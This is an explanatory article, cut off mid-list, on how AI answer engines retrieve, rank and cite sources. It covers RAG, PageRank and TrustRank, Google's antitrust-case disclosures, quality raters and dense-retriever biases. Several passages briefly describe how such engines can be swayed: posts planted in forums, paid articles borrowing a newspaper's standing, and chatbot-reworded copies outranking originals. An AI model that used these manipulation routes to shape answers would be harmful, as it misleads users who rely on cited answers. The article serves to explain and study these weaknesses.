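# How AI answer engines weight source authority, and who decides

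## How a question becomes a cited answer

An answer engine searches for documents and has a language model write an answer from them, usually with citations. Examples include ChatGPT with web search, Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, and Perplexity. A conventional search engine returns a list of links for the reader to choose from, but an answer engine does most of the choosing itself, so how it weights sources largely determines what the reader is told.

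AI answer engines use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model answers from documents fetched when the question arrives as well as from its training. Companies also use the term "grounding" for supplying a model with retrieved documents so that it bases its answer on them. Outsiders know about the process from the companies' documentation, from search marketers who read the data ChatGPT sends to their browsers, and from academics who query the engines through their programming interfaces (APIs), but they can't tell from these sources how a company scores a page.

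An AI answer engine takes roughly eight steps to turn a question such as "which antivirus program should I buy?" into a cited answer, though products divide the steps differently and some steps repeat.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | The question, the conversation so far, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | A search, or an answer from memory | The model's developer; the user can often force a search |
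| Query fan-out | The question, sometimes the user's location and saved memories | Several search queries | The model, as its developer trained and instructed it |
| Retrieval | The queries | Candidate pages | Whoever runs the index; site owners can keep their pages out |
| Reranking | Candidates from all the queries | One ordered list | The operator of the search system |
| Cutting to fit | The ordered list | Titles, snippets or passages | The product's developer |
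| Writing | The question, the extracts, the system prompt, the model's training | Prose | The model's developer |
| Attaching citations | The prose and the extracts | Links tied to stretches of text | The product's developer |
| Final checks | The draft answer | The answer, a changed answer or a refusal | The product's developer |

### Deciding to search, and what to search for

According to Anthropic's developer page *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on current prices or on products that might have changed, and answers directly when it draws on stable knowledge. The antivirus question should therefore trigger a search. In practice, it is hard to predict when an answer engine will search. In *How ChatGPT Actually Picks Sources*, Mohanadasan describes reading the traffic between ChatGPT and his browser for several days. He asked ten questions deliberately chosen to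 be current, and ChatGPT did not search for three of them. It also answered from memory when he asked for the latest treatment guidelines for type 2 diabetes. When a model doesn't search, a website can affect the answer only through what the model learned in training.

If the model does search, it rarely sends the user's exact words. Query fan-out means splitting one question into several related searches. Google's guide for website owners gives the example of a question about a lawn full of weeds, which might become searches for the best herbicides, for removing weeds without chemicals and for preventing them. The antivirus question might become "best antivirus 2026", "antivirus lab test results" and "antivirus renewal price". According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may also include the user's location and saved memories in its queries, and may search again after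 getting the first results.

The most detailed measurements come from *What Drives AI Citations?* by Chen and Koudas (2026), who repeatedly put 651 questions about US home internet service to small OpenAI and Google models through the companies' APIs. The OpenAI model wrote roughly four keyword-style queries per question and kept 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of its queries and, more importantly, a brand the user had not named to 28%. Google's model stayed closer to the original wording and added such a brand to only 5% of its queries. When the OpenAI model was given the same question twice on the same day, its two sets of queries overlapped by 2.7% and its two sets of cited pages by 15%.

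So a source can gain an advantage before any search runs. Chen and Koudas asked the same models, with search switched off, which brands they would recommend. When that list included a brand for a question, ChatGPT wrote a brand into its queries 67% of the time, against 11% otherwise. Some queries also name the website to search, using the "site:" operator, which confines a search to one website. Olivier de Segonzac, co-founder of the search consultancy Resoneo, reports in Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT’s retrieval stack* that in August 2026 the operator appeared in 3.5% of queries in ChatGPT's fast free mode and 58.1% in its paid reasoning mode at high effort. De Segonzac and Mohanadasan both sell advice on search visibility. Anyone willing to take the time can use a browser to see the fields they found in the traffic, at least until OpenAI changes them, but their percentages depend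 heavily on which questions they chose to ask.

### From candidate pages to a cited sentence

The retriever picks candidate documents for a query from an index, a searchable record of pages that a crawler has visited. Google uses its Search index and says that its AI features rely on the ranking and quality systems behind ordinary search. ChatGPT uses OpenAI's own index and outside suppliers. Website owners can keep their pages out but cannot guarantee that they are included. Google requires that a page be eligible to appear in Search with a snippet and that the site be included in its generative features, and OpenAI asks sites to admit its search crawler. According to OpenAI, a company building a product on its tool can also restrict the search with a list of up to 100 domains to allow or block.

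Chen and Koudas found that 93% of the pages Gemini cited were missing from Google's public top 50 results for the queries Gemini had written. Google's phrase "rooted in" the core ranking systems therefore does not seem to mean that the model reads down the list a person would see. Google's consumer products may behave differently from the small model that Chen and Koudas tested.

A reranker then reorders the candidates. It is slower than the retriever, so systems generally apply it to a short list. In the API replay, ChatGPT's search tool pooled the results of about four queries into a single reordered list. On average, the model consulted 26 pages and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages in first place and 3.5% of those between eleventh and twentieth. How well a page's text matched the queries explained little of the order, and the rest reflects signals that Chen and Koudas could not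 observe. OpenAI says only that it uses "multiple factors" meant to surface relevant and reliable information.

The system next cuts the pages down, because a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window) and processing text costs money and takes time. Anthropic lets Claude write and run code that filters search results before they enter the context window. In ChatGPT's fast mode, de Segonzac found that a typical result from OpenAI's index consisted of the address, the full title and a snippet of about 200 characters from around the page's main heading. The snippet was the same whatever the user had asked, and in one case it contained only a table of contents. ChatGPT opened no page in 93% of fast-mode answers, so a laboratory's forty-page comparison of antivirus programs could reach the model as only a headline, a byline and a date.

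ChatGPT cited 74% of the pages it opened and 7% of those it retrieved but did not open. That gap probably overstates how much being read in full helps a page get cited, since the model presumably opens pages it was already more likely to cite.

The model then writes the answer, drawing on both the extracts and its training data. Chen and Koudas found that 46% of the brands ChatGPT named without prompting in the home-internet answers had no support in any cited page. The model could recommend an antivirus program simply because the name appeared often in its training data.

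Citations are attached to specific passages in an answer. Google returns each citation with a web address and the start and end positions of the passage it supports, while Anthropic includes up to 150 characters of the cited source. The link shows only what the system presents as support. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) points out that a linked page can fail to support the sentence, and OpenAI warns users that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

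The final checks are the least documented step. Microsoft's Bing team has said its grounding systems may decline to answer when evidence is missing, stale or conflicting, according to Search Engine Journal's *Bing Team Describes How Grounding Differs From Search Indexing*. Declining to answer also involves weighing sources, because someone has to decide which disagreements are serious enough to count as a conflict.

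### Where a source gains weight

RAG takes its name from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system was far simpler than current products, and its central formula is still the clearest way to see where a source can come to count for more:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is a possible answer and *z* is one of the handful of documents that the retriever ranks highest. The term *p(z | x)* is the weight the retriever gives a document for this question, and *p(y | x, z)* is the probability that the model produces the answer after reading that document. Multiplying these two terms for each document and adding the results gives the probability of the answer.

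To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the retriever finds two pages for the antivirus question: a laboratory's test report, with weight 0.7, and a paid article praising Product A on a newspaper's website, with weight 0.3. The model would recommend Product A with probability 0.2 after reading the report and 0.9 after reading the paid article. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. If the vendor improves the article's position until the retriever weights the pages equally, the overall probability rises to 0.55, though the model treats each page as before. If the original weights stay the same but the model becomes more sceptical of advertising, so that it recommends Product A with probability only 0.3 after reading the paid article, the overall probability falls to 0.23.

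A source can therefore gain weight through retrieval, through filtering, or through how closely the model's answer follows it once retrieved. If a filter removes the paid article, the report has all the weight and the probability falls to 0.2, with no change to the model. Filters can also admit only sources on an approved list.

In the original system the retriever's weight came from embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for a text's meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. One network turned each passage into an embedding *d(z)*, another did the same for the question, *q(x)*, and the weight grew with the match between them:

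$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(d(z)^{\top} q(x)\right)$$

This expression has no term for the author or the publisher. One was hardly necessary, because the documents were all 100-word pieces of Wikipedia, about 21 million in total, from a single December 2018 copy. Which publisher to trust became a question once developers applied the same method to the open web. The model's memory, however, played a role from the start. On one standard set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that the system answered 11.8% correctly even when no retrieved document contained the answer.

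Current products depart from the formula in several ways. The formula weighs one answer per document, but these products generally place many extracts in the context together, so one page can change how the model uses another. The model also writes its own queries and may search again. A source's rank can affect how the model uses it, as well as whether the model sees it at all. Chen and Koudas showed models the same eight sources in different orders. OpenAI's model cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last, while Google's model showed no such effect.

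The division is still useful because there is separate evidence for each part. Among pages of the same website, how often and how high ChatGPT's search returned a page explained 32% of the variation in citation counts, while all the measured properties of the page itself explained 2.8%. Among pages at equal rank, those on websites that the model would have named from memory had 1.6 times the odds of being cited.

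### Relevance, authority, reliability and provenance

The paid article helps to keep apart four ideas that discussions of "trusted sources" tend to run together.

Relevance is how well a document matches the query, regardless of how trustworthy the document is. If the vendor's article is headlined "Which antivirus program should you buy?", it is highly relevant to a user who asks that question.

Source authority is the standing a system gives a source before checking the particular claim. If a vendor buys space in a newspaper for an article, an engine that judges pages by their website would give that article the newspaper's standing, even though the vendor did nothing else to earn it.

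Source reliability is how often a source's claims are true. Here the article may do badly, since a vendor has every reason to flatter its own product. Reliability is a fact about the source, and the authority a system assigns may not match it. The system can also underrate a source. A volunteer who tests antivirus programs carefully and posts the results on an obscure site, for example, may be highly reliable but have no authority.

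Provenance is the record of where a text or claim came from and how it reached the reader. A full record would show that the vendor wrote the article and paid for it. The newspaper may print a notice saying so at the top of the page, but if the system cuts the page to 200 characters and the notice falls outside them, the notice cannot affect the model's answer.

### Fetched, cited and mentioned

Studies of answer engines often report which sources an engine "uses", but that word covers at least three events, which Mohanadasan separates. An engine fetches a page when it loads the page into the model's context, usually out of the reader's sight. It cites a page when it links a particular sentence to that page. It mentions a brand when the brand's name appears in the answer, even if nothing in the answer comes from the brand's own page. For questions of fact, the nearest equivalent to a mention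 is a repeated claim, where the answer states what a page says, with or without a link to it.

ChatGPT often fetches pages from some sites but rarely cites them. In Mohanadasan's small sample of mostly technology questions, it fetched Reddit pages 278 times and cited 11, and fetched YouTube pages 201 times and cited none. He suspects that search returns only a video's description, not its transcript, which leaves little text to cite. De Segonzac saw ChatGPT retrieve papers from arXiv, a repository of scientific preprints, more than 2,600 times and cite them 10 times. Products also differ in how often they cite a site, and Reddit accounted for 13% of Gemini's citations in the home-internet answers.

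ChatGPT may not always find a page through search before citing it. In Chen and Koudas's replay, all 22,315 web addresses that ChatGPT cited had come back from its own search. De Segonzac, watching the consumer product, found some cited links that matched no search result. Nearly all of them were the home pages of well-known sites, and he suspects that the model wrote them from memory. Both findings can be right, because the API and the product are different systems. He measured the overlap between the brands named by the API and those named by the product at 0.23 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. ChatGPT's own modes overlapped with one another by only 0.25 to 0.37, so the low overlap does not by itself discredit research done through the API.

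Counting citations is the easiest of these measurements because the links are visible, but it is also the most likely to miss influence. A model might base its recommendation on ten forum threads and then cite a magazine that happens to agree. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* addresses part of this problem by measuring how often an engine selects a page separately from how much the page appears to shape the answer's text. Missed influence also matters for manipulation, because a post planted in a forum could sway the antivirus recommendation without appearing among its links.

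## How search engines score the authority of a site

Search engines rate the authority of many pages in their index before anyone types a question. Google's AI features rely on its ordinary ranking systems, so these ratings can affect which pages reach the model. Search engines base the ratings on links, lists of trusted sites, clicks and the judgements of paid human raters. Most of the details are secret, but the US antitrust case against Google made some public.

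### Links as votes

PageRank is the best-known way of scoring authority from links. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, described it with two colleagues in 1998. It treats a link as a vote for the page it leads to. A vote from a high-scoring page counts for more, and a page that links to many others divides its vote among them. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, define the score as follows:

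$$r(p) = \alpha \sum_{q \to p} \frac{r(q)}{\omega(q)} + \frac{1-\alpha}{N}$$

Here *r(p)* is the score of page *p*, the sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, *ω(q)* is the number of links on page *q*, and *N* is the number of pages on the web. The damping factor *α*, usually 0.85, is the share of the total score that comes from links. The rest is divided equally among all pages. A page's PageRank is the share of visits it would receive from a reader who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page.

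Take a web of three pages in which A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Each page starts with 0.15 / 3 = 0.05, and links supply the remainder:

$$A = 0.05 + 0.85\,C$$
$$B = 0.05 + 0.85 \cdot \tfrac{A}{2}$$
$$C = 0.05 + 0.85\left(\tfrac{A}{2} + B\right)$$

Each score depends on the others, so a computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. If every page starts at one third, the first round gives 0.33 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.48 for C. The scores settle at about 0.39, 0.21 and 0.40. A and B each have one incoming link, but A scores almost twice as high because it gets the whole vote of C, the highest-scoring page, while B gets only half of A's.

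The formula doesn't depend on what a page contains, and anyone can create links. If the owner of B sets up ten new pages that only link to B, each one receives the small share that every page gets and passes most of it to B. B's score rises from 0.21 to 0.24 and A's falls from 0.39 to 0.30, so B goes from 55% of A's score to 79% without improving.

### Trust that starts from chosen sites

Gyöngyi and his co-authors, two at Stanford and one at Yahoo, designed TrustRank to deal with this problem. They kept the voting and changed who gets the starting score. A person examines a small number of sites and marks the good ones as "seeds". The seeds divide the whole starting score among themselves, and everyone else starts with nothing:

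$$t(p) = \alpha \sum_{q \to p} \frac{t(q)}{\omega(q)} + (1-\alpha)\,d(p)$$

For a seed, *d(p)* is one divided by the number of seeds, and for any other page it is zero. Trust then spreads along links, weakening at each step and dividing among the links when a page has several. The method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. But spammers can get links from good pages by posting them on an unmoderated message board, or by hosting something useful, such as a copy of a software manual, next to their spam.

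The two methods give these scores for the three-page web:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| PageRank, with ten spam pages linking to B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| TrustRank, with A as the only seed | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| TrustRank, with C as the only seed | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.45 |

Under TrustRank, the ten spam pages have no effect because no trusted page links to them, so they have no trust to pass on. But the leading page now depends on which seed the operator picked. The last two rows use the same links with different seeds.

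Gyöngyi and colleagues started from the 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. To find useful seeds, they ran PageRank with all the links reversed, which favours sites from which a reader can reach many others. Many of the top-ranked sites were spam that copied entire web directories, so the researchers kept only those of the top 25,000 sites that the major directories listed, about 7,900. Gyöngyi inspected the first 1,250 himself and accepted 178 as seeds.

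He accepted a site as a seed only if it was free of spam and a clearly identifiable authority, such as a government body, an educational institution or a company, controlled its contents. The researchers required such an authority because they expected these sites to stay good for longer. Though practical, this is an editorial rule, and it puts institutions ahead of individuals before the algorithm runs. The volunteer antivirus tester's site would not qualify as a seed. If no trusted site linked to it either, TrustRank would give it a score of zero, the same as a spam site that nobody links to. About 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links.

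TrustRank worked best at the top of the ranking. Gyöngyi judged a separate sample of 1,000 sites, of which 748 proved usable, and the team divided each ranking into 20 groups. Almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, while the five highest TrustRank groups contained virtually none. The advantage was smaller across the top ten TrustRank groups, where 86% of the sampled sites were good, against 82% of the whole usable sample. Gyöngyi had also chosen the seeds, which the researchers acknowledged as a possible source of bias. He could not assess 43 of the sampled sites, mainly East Asian ones, because they lacked English translations. Someone with the same limits would presumably leave such sites out of a seed list too.

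In this study, a "good" site was one that Gyöngyi judged was not trying to deceive search engines. He did not check whether its claims were true, so a software company's flattering page about its own antivirus program could pass.

### What the antitrust case disclosed about Google

In 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in 2025 the court considered remedies. Two U.S. Department of Justice exhibits from the remedies stage describe how Google scores pages: *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025, PXR0357) and *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025, PXR0356).

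Both are notes of calls, with no transcript or sworn testimony. The engineers were talking to James Allan, the computer scientist Google had hired as its expert, with Google's lawyers on the line. Google was arguing at the time against sharing data with rivals, so its engineers had a reason to stress how much work the scoring had taken and how easily a competitor could copy it. There is less reason to doubt their basic description of how the scoring works, and the judge cited the Kim notes in his findings.

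Google uses over 100 "raw" signals, according to the Nayak notes. A raw signal is a simple measurement, such as a count of clicks. Google combines raw signals into a few top-level signals, and then combines those into a final score for each page. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) compares a top-level signal to the capstone of a pyramid, with layers of smaller signals beneath it. In the Nayak notes, a top-level signal is a weighted sum of logarithms:

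$$S = \sum_i w_i \log x_i$$

where *xᵢ* is a raw signal and *wᵢ* its weight. With a logarithm, each doubling adds the same amount. If one of the raw signals were a count of links, going from 10 links to 20 would help a site exactly as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The weights are not public.

Google uses relevance and authority as separate top-level signals. Its relevance score, called T* for topicality, is based on the links leading to a page, the words on the page and how long users stayed there before returning to the results. Q* measures quality, which Kim equated with trustworthiness. T* depends on the query, whereas Q* is "largely static and largely related to the site rather than the query", according to the Kim notes. As an exception, Google may favour a more technical site over a high-quality general one for a narrow technical question.

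A mostly fixed score for each site is close to source authority as defined earlier. The vendor's paid article could benefit from the newspaper's score, though Google now has a separate policy against this practice. The score also matters before ranking, because quality and popularity signals help Google decide how often to revisit a page. Google may therefore use an older copy of a page from a site with a low score.

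PageRank is still one input to Q*, but Kim described it as a signal of "distance from a known good source", which sounds more like TrustRank than the 1998 formula. Google's patent *Producing a ranking for pages using distances in a web-link graph* (2018) covers a method of this kind. It assigns a length to each link, measures the shortest route from chosen seed pages to every other page, and gives closer pages better scores. The score uses the distance to, for example, the third-closest seed instead of the closest, presumably so that one careless link from a seed cannot raise a page's score very much. The patent's examples of seeds include the *New York Times*. Search Engine Journal cautions that Google does not use all its patents and may not use them as written. Neither exhibit identifies Google's known good sources or who chose them.

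It is also unclear how much of Q* comes from links. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that Allan testified that most of the quality signal "is derived from the webpage itself", but in the opinion those words come from a question the plaintiffs' lawyers asked him. The judge took the question as a sign that they accepted the point, but he himself found only that quality measures draw "largely from sources other than user data", which could include links as well as a page's text.

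Google uses clicks mainly through Navboost, which a Google witness described as a giant table. It records how often users click on a given page after a given query, broken down by location and device type, and uses the most recent 13 months of data. It probably favours names that people already recognise, since users tend to click on them. Nayak explained that Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to whether a user was well served. Clicks also depend on where a link appears. An early signal compared how often Google showed a link with how often users clicked on it. For a query such as "currency conversion", the first result drew clicks partly because it was first, and the signal would have kept it there. An engineer then corrected the measure for position.

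Google can also re-rank pages after its main system has selected them, using components that the Nayak notes call "twiddlers". The notes do not give an example, so the public record does not show how often twiddlers favour particular kinds of source.

### Curves that engineers set

According to Kim, engineers "hand-craft" almost every signal. They take a measurement and pass it through a curve, often a sigmoid, which is shaped like a flattened S:

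$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x-m)}}$$

The output stays near 0 when the measurement *x* is well below the midpoint *m*, and near 1 when it is well above. The value of *k* sets how sharply the output rises in between. In an invented example, a signal counts the sites linking to a page, and *k* is 0.1. A page with 75 linking sites scores 0.92 if an engineer sets the midpoint at 50, but 0.08 if the engineer sets it at 100.

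For most signals, Google fits the curve by regression, a statistical method that finds the values that best match a body of data. The data include the content of pages, user clicks and labels from human raters. In the extreme case, an engineer looks at the data and picks the midpoint by hand. Kim said Google worked this way so that engineers would know what to fix when something broke. He considered Microsoft's more complex machine-learned systems harder to repair. The exceptions at Google are RankBrain and DeepRank, which use language models.

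A "hand-crafted" signal applies a curve to every page it covers, rather than a score that an engineer types in for each newspaper. But somebody decides where a site begins to count as trustworthy, and according to the Kim notes, Google can change how a signal treats unusual cases in response to "media/public attention challenges". The examples that follow in the notes are redacted.

Two such cases stayed in the public version. One is the content farm, a site that publishes huge numbers of cheap articles to attract search traffic and show advertisements. Kim recalled farms paying students 50 cents an article and producing thousands of articles on each topic. Nayak explained that Google had been judging quality partly by how many other documents linked to a page. The farms' articles were ranking despite being of little use, so Google set up a page quality team to work out which source was authoritative.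 Kim said this happened 17 years before the call, around 2008. He added that page quality is still what people complain about most, and that AI has made the problem worse.

In the other case, the press reported that the first result for the query "did the Holocaust occur" was a page by a Holocaust denier. Ranking by relevance can easily produce this result, because deniers ask the question in those words and historians seldom do. The Nayak notes record only that Google "innovated so that reliable, quality results appear first", not which signal it changed or whether the change affected other queries.

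Nayak drew the wider lesson that a mix of results suits some queries better than others. Someone who searches for "Michael Jordan" may want any of several people, so a mix is useful, but for the Holocaust question it could put a denial page beside the histories. To treat the two queries differently, Google has to decide that the Holocaust question has a settled answer, and somewhere in its systems it has to make that kind of decision for every disputed subject. The Holocaust answer is beyond reasonable doubt, but the answer for a contested medical treatment might not be, and the exhibits contain no rule for telling such cases apart.

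Complaints also reveal errors unevenly. A journalist noticed a shocking result for a short, obvious query, but hardly anyone would notice if a vendor's misleading page ranked first for a question about obscure software. Answer engines may write long, specific searches of this kind themselves.

These documents don't contain enough information to recompute a site's score. In the public version of the Kim notes, a sentence that begins "Q* is about" ends in a redaction. Redactions also hide the plotted curves and, in the Nayak notes, the name of the component that combines the signals into one score. Kim pointed out that an earlier leak of internal Google documents also named components without giving their curves and thresholds. The court ordered Google to share some index data with rivals, but not its quality and popularity scores.

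### What quality raters do

Google pays people called "search quality raters" to judge its results. It has more than 10,000 of them around the world, according to the transcript in Search Engine Roundtable's *Video On Google Search Quality Evaluators/Raters*, and runs hundreds of thousands of tests a year to see whether proposed changes would improve search. Raters study a public manual and take a test on it. The edition in Google (2025) is more than 180 pages long.

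In a typical test, as Google describes it, a rater sees two sets of results for the same query, one from the current system and one from a version with a proposed change, and judges how well the pages in each set serve the query. Raters also grade individual pages for expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness. For a recipe, a rater would look up whether the author has cooking credentials, whether other food websites have mentioned the author, and whether the author's other recipes have good reviews. The rater is checking the author's reputation and doesn't have to cook the dish. A rater who does this research through a search engine will tend to find the reputations that search engines already favour.

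Google has long insisted that the ratings do not directly affect where a page ranks. "Nobody is deciding that any given source is 'authoritative' or 'trustworthy,'" Google writes in its account of the raters' work. The court record supports the claim about individual pages but shows that Google uses ratings for more than checking quality. Kim listed rater labels among the data to which Google fits its signals. The District Court found that Google trained RankEmbed, a machine-learned ranking model, on search logs and raters' scores. The ratings as a whole therefore help determine how the system scores pages that no rater has seen, even though a low rating for one page does not change that page's rank.

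Google's public statements have moved in the same direction. Marie Haynes, a search consultant, records that in 2018 Danny Sullivan, then Google's public liaison for search, replied "We don't use it that way" when asked whether Google used rater data for machine learning. That post is no longer online. Google has since disclosed that it uses ratings to give its algorithms positive and negative examples of search results, according to Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*, a former rater's account. Google has not disclosed whether trustworthiness grades feed into Q* in particular, or whether it relies mostly on the raters' judgements of how well a page answers the query.

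Website owners often read Google's rater manual as instructions for ranking well. John Mueller of Google wrote in May 2026 that it is not a guide to search ranking. Search Engine Roundtable replied that it is a guide to the pages Google wants to rank. Both descriptions fit the evidence, since a rater's idea of a trustworthy site affects rankings only through signals a machine can measure, such as links and clicks, and these can fail to capture what the rater saw.

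Raters now also judge AI-written answers. Google added examples of AI Overviews to the manual in September 2025, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*. The former rater says the disclosed uses of the ratings include evaluating and training AI-powered search.

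## What happens to authority when pages are retrieved for a language model

A search engine's authority score for a site affects an AI answer only if the system that fetches pages for the model uses that score. Many of these systems find pages by comparing embeddings, and the basic form of this method doesn't consider who published a page. Authority can still affect which pages are retrieved, either through the system's training data or because a builder adds it as a factor.

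### Matching by meaning

The original RAG system produced its embeddings with a pair of networks called a dual encoder. A dual encoder processes the documents in advance, so when a question arrives it only has to encode the question and compare the embeddings. This makes the method fast enough for very large collections, but the system has to reduce each page to numbers before it receives the question.

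The system usually compares two lists by taking their dot product, which means multiplying them number by number and adding the results. In an invented example with two numbers per list (real embeddings have hundreds or more), the antivirus question becomes (0.8, 0.6), the laboratory's test report becomes (0.6, 0.8), and the vendor's paid article, whose headline repeats the question, also becomes (0.8, 0.6). The report scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The article scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.00, so it ranks first.

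Many systems use cosine similarity, which *TrustRAG* (2026) gives in its standard form:

$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{d}) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{d}\|}$$

Here **q** is the question's embedding and **d** is the document's. Dividing by their magnitudes makes the score depend only on the angle between them. The embeddings in the example all have magnitude 1, so both methods give the same scores.

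Cosine similarity, like the original RAG formula, has no term for the publisher. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that another early system had no way to assess a source's credibility.

An encoder can still learn something like authority from its training. Developers show it questions paired with documents that people have labelled as relevant, and adjust it until those documents score higher. If the labellers favour well-known institutions, the encoder may learn to give higher scores to text that reads like theirs. It may also learn to respond to the publisher's name if the name appears in the text. And if the system skips the division by magnitude, a document with a large-magnitude embedding scores higher on every question it roughly fits, so magnitude could act as a general mark of quality. In each case, a single score combines authority and relevance,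 and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### FastSearch and Google's AI Overviews

The best-documented commercial example is Google's FastSearch. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in September 2025 that Google uses FastSearch "to ground its Gemini models". FastSearch relies on a set of ranking signals called RankEmbed and produces a short ranked list of web results. It is faster than ordinary Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but the court found that its results are lower in quality than Search's fully ranked results. The finding rests on testimony by Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of Search, and includes no figures for either difference.

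According to a U.S. Department of Justice exhibit containing notes of a call with Google engineer Pandu Nayak, RankEmbed is a dual encoder that compares queries and documents by dot product, and its embeddings reflect unspecified "other signals" as well as meaning. Google also trained it partly on human raters' scores, so if the raters marked down untrustworthy pages, RankEmbed may have learned to do the same.

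In ordinary Search, RankEmbed is one top-level signal alongside others for quality and popularity, so a low quality score can lower the ranking of a page that matches the query well. It is unclear whether FastSearch has the same check. The court describes FastSearch as "derived primarily from the RankEmbed model". That wording allows for FastSearch also using a site's quality score, Q*, but doesn't confirm that it does.

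According to the call notes, RankEmbed can do poorly on rare queries, but Nayak testified at the earlier trial that a later version, RankEmbedBERT, was particularly helpful for them. Both could be true if RankEmbed helps when combined with other signals but is weaker when ranking depends mainly on it. That weakness would be a problem for answer engines, which often write long and unusual queries.

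The trade press went further than the court. Search Engine Journal's *Google Antitrust Case* said in its headline that AI Overviews use FastSearch, not links. It quoted Ryan Jones, founder of the search-marketing company SERPrecon, who guessed that Google probably skips many spam and quality signals for FastSearch. Search Engine Land's *Google FastSearch* also said that FastSearch powers AI Overviews, and that FastSearch's signals focus on meaning instead of "traditional authority metrics".

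Some evidence supports the claim that AI Overviews use FastSearch, though the court did not say so. It described AI Overviews as summaries of search results, and the Nayak notes list only the Gemini app and Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers, as users of FastSearch. But AI Overviews run on a customised Gemini model, so the court's phrase "its Gemini models" could include them. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) connects AI Overviews to FastSearch, citing a deposition by Phiroze Parakh of Google. That document is one side's summary of the testimony, and the judge's findings on FastSearch do not repeat the connection.

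There is much less evidence that AI Overviews ignore links or authority. The court did not find that FastSearch leaves out either. Vasant (2025) reports in *Google executives worried about 'ceding a new ecosystem' to AI search* that Reid agreed in court that AI Overviews incorporate Google's search quality and ranking systems. Search Engine Land also attributes the phrase "good enough for grounding" to page 35 of the opinion, but it does not appear on that page. The publication takes "fewer documents" to mean that FastSearch searches only part of Google's index, but the phrase could equally mean a short list drawn from the whole index.

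On 15 May 2026, Google published what PPC Land calls its first consolidated guide to how content appears in its generative AI products. Google writes that AI Overviews and AI Mode are "rooted in our core Search ranking and quality systems", and that they depend on ranking systems that focus on high-quality content and other systems that block spam. If this holds for every page the model receives, it contradicts Jones's guess.

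The guide and the court's findings are compatible because RankEmbed is one of Google's core ranking signals, so a product could run on FastSearch and still be "rooted in" the core systems. Neither document gives the weight of Q* in choosing pages for a model, and Google may have changed the system in the year between Reid's testimony and the guide.

### What retrievers learn to prefer

Outsiders can't test RankEmbed directly, but they can test retrievers that researchers have released. Tests of these retrievers show that training can make them favor documents for reasons that have little to do with whether the documents answer the question.

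One bias in retrieval is a preference for machine-written text. Dai and colleagues called it "source bias" in 2024, though it concerns how a text was written, not its publisher's standing. Xion and Nejdl (2026) investigated its origin in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. They used a collection of scientific claims (SciFact) and one of general questions (NQ320K), in which every human-written passage was paired with a rewrite by the language model Llama 2 that was meant to keep the same meaning. They mixed the two versions together and checked which version of the right passage each retriever ranked first.

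A retriever called Contriever initially favoured people. On SciFact it put the right human passage first for 27.7% of queries and the right machine version first for 22.7%. The picture reversed after training on MS MARCO, a large and widely used set of queries with passages labelled as relevant:

| Contriever on SciFact | Human version first | Machine version first | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
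| Before MS MARCO | 27.7% | 22.7% | +19.9% |
| After MS MARCO | 24.0% | 31.0% | −25.5% |

The last column divides the gap by the average of the two scores. The paper's printed formula divides by their sum, but its figures match the average. On NQ320K, Contriever went from +17.7% to −22.6%. Another retriever, E5, at first strongly favoured machine text on SciFact and human text on NQ320K. After training on MS MARCO, it favoured machine text on both, though less strongly than before on SciFact. A 2023 model produced the rewrites, so the effect may be larger or smaller for text from current models.

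It is less clear why the labels have this effect. An earlier hypothesis was that retrievers favour machine writing because it tends to have low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict it. But when Xion and Nejdl measured predictability using the retrievers' own networks, it agreed with relevance only about as often as chance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes instead that surface features of the labelled passages happen to correlate with relevance, so the retriever learns them as a shortcut. If so, someone who had a chatbot reword the laboratory's antivirus report could outrank the laboratory without adding any information.

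Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, looked for simpler shortcuts. They built pairs of documents from Wikipedia articles that differed in one respect, with 250 queries for each test. Retrievers gave higher scores to:

- a single sentence containing the answer than to the same sentence followed by the rest of the article;
- a document with the answer at the start than to one with it further down;
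- a document that spelled a name as the query did than to one using another form of the same name;
- a document that repeated the name from the query.

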